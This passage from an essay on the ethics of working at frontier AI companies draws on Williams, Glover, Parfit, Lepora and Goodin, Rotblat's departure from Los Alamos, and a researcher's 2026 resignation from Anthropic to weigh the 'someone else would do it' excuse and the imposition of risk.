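Saunders's experience shows why the choice of judge matters. He was disturbed that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't say whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the "Critical" risk level. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release models at the two highest levels unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI agreed. But the chief executive, rather than anyone independent, still made the main decision about whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule the internal safety group.

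He had hoped that a Californian agency proposed in SB 1047 could represent the public in such decisions, but Anthropic successfully argued for removing it from the bill, partly on the grounds that its mandate was too vague. A reader of his essay quoted Oliver Habryka's view that companies that try to answer to the whole public often become secretive because people misunderstand them. Habryka preferred a small, trusted group that examines the decisions closely and is itself open to public view. An embedded evaluator that can publish without the company's permission comes close to this.

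Individual employees need stopping conditions too. Carlsmith said that losing the ability to write publicly about AI would be a strong reason for him to leave Anthropic, and that he would try to manage his finances so that he could afford to. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company, and to watch for changes that turn a safety job into something else. An employee could also commit in advance to leaving if they are moved to capability work for more than, say, three months.

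The blogger Lovkush suggested to an Anthropic capabilities researcher that staff publish their personal red lines. The researcher expected people to copy a meaningless standard statement. Lovkush then proposed that staff publicly state every six months that they had weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. People could copy that statement too. A private conversation every six months with someone outside the company would be harder to fake, because the outsider could compare each answer with the last one.

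Before signing a contract, a new employee should also find out what they may say after leaving. When Saunders left OpenAI, he received an agreement under which departing staff could lose shares they already owned if they criticised the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice after it became public. An employee who plans to resign as a warning needs to be free to explain why, or the warning may never reach anyone.

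## Does "someone else would do it" justify taking part?

Some philosophers think taking part can be wrong even when it would have better consequences than refusing. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers him a well-paid job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will probably push the research harder.

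Williams made the job as attractive as he could. George's family would gain, and his taking it would delay the weapons. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their effects on everyone's welfare, should find it obvious that George ought to take the job. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams doubted that this could be the right answer.

Williams objected that the calculation ignores the special responsibility people have for their own acts. On the utilitarian view, if George refuses and the other chemist builds worse weapons, George is responsible for those too, which Williams called negative responsibility. According to Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*, Williams thought this doctrine undermines a person's integrity, meaning the connection between what people do and the convictions they most identify with. If George must drop his opposition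 whenever someone else's plans make that useful, his actions depend on other people's plans rather than his own convictions.

Consequentialists can answer that George is being squeamish, and that his children and the weapons' future victims will suffer for it. Williams replied that this accusation only persuades people who already look at their own moral feelings from the outside. Consequentialists can also point to side effects, such as the guilt George would feel or the example he would set. Williams didn't think these changed the answer, because guilt about doing the best thing is irrational by utilitarian standards and hardly anyone would notice what George did.

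Peter Railton gave a better answer in 1984. A consequentialist can want people to have firm commitments, because such people usually do more good over a lifetime, even if their commitments sometimes lead them to choose worse. George might then be wrong to refuse, even though it would be good if more chemists were like him.

Williams's argument appeals to a person's own convictions, so its implications differ from person to person. A researcher who believes that nobody should build superintelligence is in George's position when a frontier company offers her a job. Carlsmith, by contrast, had already spent years trying to make AI go well, and helping to design Claude's character continues that work. Integrity doesn't always outweigh the consequences of refusing. In Williams's other example, a traveller called Jim can shoot one of twenty captives himself or let a captain's men kill them all.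 Williams allowed that Jim might be right to shoot, though he denied that this was obvious. If a participant could prevent a catastrophe, the choice would look more like Jim's than George's.

### Glover's replies to the excuse

Jonathan Glover argued in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; in Polish, Glover, 2003) that accepting this excuse would make almost any evil job defensible, because someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

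Glover separated the claim that my act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. To test the first, he imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The bandits then develop scruples, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from each of 100 bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still lose all their food. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which equals one whole lunch. He called this the principle of divisibility.

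The divisibility principle applies when harm comes in degrees, as it does when many engineers each bring the transition forward by a couple of hours. It doesn't apply to an election, where a vote that doesn't change the winner has no share in the result. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) describes a class in which a student objected that a person's share may be so small that causing it isn't wrong. The objection is fair, because the principle shows only that the share isn't zero.

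Glover thought that "What if everyone did that?", a common reply to the chemist who says someone else would do exactly the same work, fails. If we describe the act fully, the question becomes what would happen if every chemist took such a job whenever an equally good chemist would otherwise take it, and nothing would change. If we leave out what other people will do, asking the question can lead to terrible decisions. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed by the one that didn't. An AI company that stops only because it would be good if they all stopped has the same problem.

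Glover had more hope for side effects, including some that Williams passed over:

- A chemist who refuses can look for more useful work. The rival who gets the job instead probably wouldn't have chosen work for its usefulness.
- Taking the job makes the research more respectable among colleagues. Refusing on principle slightly improves the moral climate of science, and it leaves the chemist free to campaign without looking like a hypocrite.
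- A chemist who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to lie every day, and may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

The last point is a warning to anyone who joins an AI company hoping to secretly slow it down, but it doesn't apply to most safety researchers, whose employers know what they are trying to do. Glover also admitted that side effects won't always be enough to rule out taking part. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody by refusing, and then the excuse may be valid.

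### Harms that many people cause together

Derek Parfit extended the bandit example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the New Statesman's (2025) retelling, a thousand torturers each press a button that turns up each of a thousand instruments by one notch. A thousand victims end up in severe pain, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

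Shelly Kagan (2011) asked whether consequentialists can condemn such acts without Parfit's principle. He argued that someone's act usually triggers a change. If a shop orders chickens 25 at a time, most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. Each purchase therefore adds one chicken on average. An engineer's two hours of work will probably change nothing either, but they might get a model finished just before a rival's launch and set off a response.

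However, all thousand torturers are pressing buttons, while a replacement is only waiting to start. Parfit did discuss replacements in a case about a rescue. Four people are needed to save 100 trapped miners. If I join three others, I might claim 25 of those lives as my share. But a fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could save ten other people alone. Parfit thought I should obviously save the ten, because then 110 people live.

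If a participant's harm is excused because someone else would have done the same work, the participant also loses most of the credit for any good it does, as Christiano's critic said about RLHF. Parfit's view of groups suggests another difficulty. He thought a group harms people together when those people would have been spared if all its members had acted differently, and he counted only the smallest such group. When replacements are plentiful, the current staff can't prevent the harm by leaving, so the group has to include the people who would take their jobs. Only a law or a very wide agreement is likely to reach all of them.

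### Helping without sharing the aim

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked in humanitarian aid, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that a person's blame for helping with someone else's wrong depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the helper contributes, and how freely and knowingly the helper acts. A contribution counts for more if it is central to the wrong or hard to undo. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes complicity worse, but people can be complicit without sharing it.

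On this account, a person can still be complicit even if someone else would have done the same thing in their place. An act can count as a contribution if the wrongdoer might have needed it, even if the wrong would have happened without it.

One of their cases is the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Organisers of the killing controlled many of the camps and took some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that November, while other agencies stayed because the refugees needed food and medicine. Lepora and Goodin held that aid workers can be complicit and still be right to stay, because complicity counts against an act but does not forbid it. A compromise can be justified if it does enough good and there is no less wrongful way to do that good, but the helper should still regret the wrong and try to reduce it.

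If racing to build superintelligence is wrong, a safety researcher at a frontier company contributes a little to that wrong, mostly indirectly, and may hope that the race will stop. But she usually knows the risks well, and someone like Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent, can't claim ignorance. An engineer who makes the models more capable contributes more directly and may share the aim of winning. A founder runs the race, and so is more than complicit in it.

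The comparison with the camps is imperfect because no AI company wants a catastrophe. If the companies are doing wrong, it is by taking an enormous risk with other people's lives. So a researcher who wants her company to build superintelligence first, but carefully, shares much more of its purpose than a doctor in the camps shared of the killers' purpose.

### Rotblat and the German bomb

In 1939, the year he left Poland for Liverpool, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible, and he feared that German scientists would realise it too. He thought the only way to stop Hitler from using such a weapon was to be able to retaliate, so he worked on the bomb in Britain and went to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in early 1944. He reasoned, much as today's AI companies do, that someone worse was going to build the technology.

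Rotblat described what happened next in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. In March 1944, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt to build a bomb, and he asked to leave. Security officers had assembled a file that accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets, but he rebutted the accusation. They agreed to let him go if he didn't tell his colleagues why, and he sailed for Britain in December.

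Rotblat wrote this 40 years later, so the details of the dinner may be unreliable. But his argument for joining clearly depended on the danger of a German bomb, so he had no reason to stay once that danger had gone.

Nearly all his colleagues stayed. He recalled that the most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would end the war with Japan and save American lives. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers, and he thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, later said he couldn't understand why he hadn't walked away when Germany surrendered.

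Ending the war with Japan might have been a good reason to continue. But many of them had joined for a different reason, and the new one needed its own defence, since Japan was nowhere near having a bomb. By then, people had spent years on the work, moved their families and become very interested in the result, which made it easy to find a new justification for staying. One way to test such a justification is to ask whether it would have been enough to make someone join in the first place.

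By 1942, German officials had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, so Rotblat's fear of one was out of date before he reached Los Alamos. He feared one government, but a worried AI company can fear OpenAI, then Google, then a Chinese developer, so it can almost always argue that someone else would do the work. Participants could make this argument more testable by naming the rival they fear and what would end that fear, such as a slowdown that outsiders can verify. This belongs among the stopping conditions they write down in advance.

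There is no sign that Rotblat's departure delayed the bomb. Because he had to keep quiet, his leaving also couldn't have the effect Glover hoped a principled refusal would have. But staying to object also achieved little. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan before offering it clear surrender terms. President Truman doesn't seem to have seen it before Hiroshima. After the war, scientists who had stayed helped win civilian control of atomic energy in the United States. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences on disarmament and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

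### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic much more publicly, with seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

Like Rotblat, Coxon had relied on an assumption. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that while at OpenAI, he expected governments to coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. A friend tried to persuade him to stop working on pretraining because it could endanger the world, but he carried on. He moved to Anthropic in 2026, partly for its reputation on safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that he no longer believed any company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

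Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later, and thought people used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. In his posts, he summed up Anthropic's reasoning: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

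Coxon's colleagues mostly disputed his conclusion rather than his facts. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's reply that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. Hubinger stayed anyway. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but warned in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* that if "we go too slow", the wrong people will be in charge of the technology. He also said that Coxon had been criticising the industry and not Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's statement that "Neither company is acting responsibly".

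The blogger paddo argues that Amodei accepted the diagnosis and then restated the argument Coxon had resigned over. This is partly right, because Amodei did repeat the fear that worse developers would build AI instead. But he also asked for limits on every company, and Coxon wanted pacing agreements too. They differed more over how strict the limits should be. Coxon said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities, whereas Amodei wanted to keep training models at a slower pace.

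Forlini (2026) complained, a little unfairly, that Coxon never said what people should do, though he had suggested both agreements and a ban. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, admired his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Some supporters of faster AI saw a coordinated campaign for regulation. Coxon had evidently planned the publicity, since a newspaper interview appeared 18 minutes before the posts, but that has no bearing on whether he was right.

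Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon accepted his resignation wouldn't slow the race by itself. It did have the kind of side effect Glover described, even though Coxon was almost as obscure as George. Paddo thinks the posts spread so widely because people still working at the companies confirmed them. If so, Coxon's exit was effective partly because Hubinger and others had stayed. Such a wide reach is also very unusual. Another researcher resigned from Anthropic in February with a similar warning, which got about a million views. Someone who resigned mainly to change public opinion would probably get a result closer to that one.

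Joe Benton, who had been on the British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad with Coxon, chose a middle option. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, where he could keep studying the danger without helping a company build more capable models.

### May anyone impose the smaller risk?

Coxon also objected that a private company shouldn't be making this gamble at all. That raises the question of whether a participant may impose a risk on everyone because others would otherwise impose a larger one.

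Suppose other companies would together create a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and a careful newcomer would lower the total to 15 percent, including 5 points from its own models. Everyone would be safer and so have a reason to accept the newcomer. If the total instead rose to 22 percent, the newcomer couldn't justify taking part on the grounds that people would accept it, even if it were much more careful than its rivals.

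But even in the first case, people have a reason to accept the newcomer only if they are stuck with the other companies. They might prefer that nobody took the gamble. In Williams's example, the captives understand their situation and beg Jim to accept the captain's offer. No AI company has such consent, because the companies haven't asked the public and can't ask future generations. Their owners and employees also stand to get rich if the gamble succeeds, whereas most of the people at risk own no shares.

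Every AI company can use the same excuse. Altman used it about Google, and Anthropic now uses it about less cautious rivals. If each company may impose a risk because it believes the others are worse, the excuse doesn't limit the total risk, and the companies can't all be right that they are the most careful.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since it would let one person block any policy. Even a ban would be imposed on people who haven't agreed to it, such as patients who might otherwise have lived to see a cure. It is more reasonable to ask that the public be able to decide through governments and that participants accept the decision. This consent would be only partial, because governments can't speak for people in other countries, but it is better than none.

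Amodei seems to accept some of this. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that he is uneasy about a few private companies controlling a technology that "belongs to all of us". His call for a law that could block Anthropic's own models fits that concern better than Anthropic's earlier opposition to a Californian oversight agency. A company that says it takes part only because nobody can stop the others has a particular duty not to obstruct people who are trying to stop every company, including itself.
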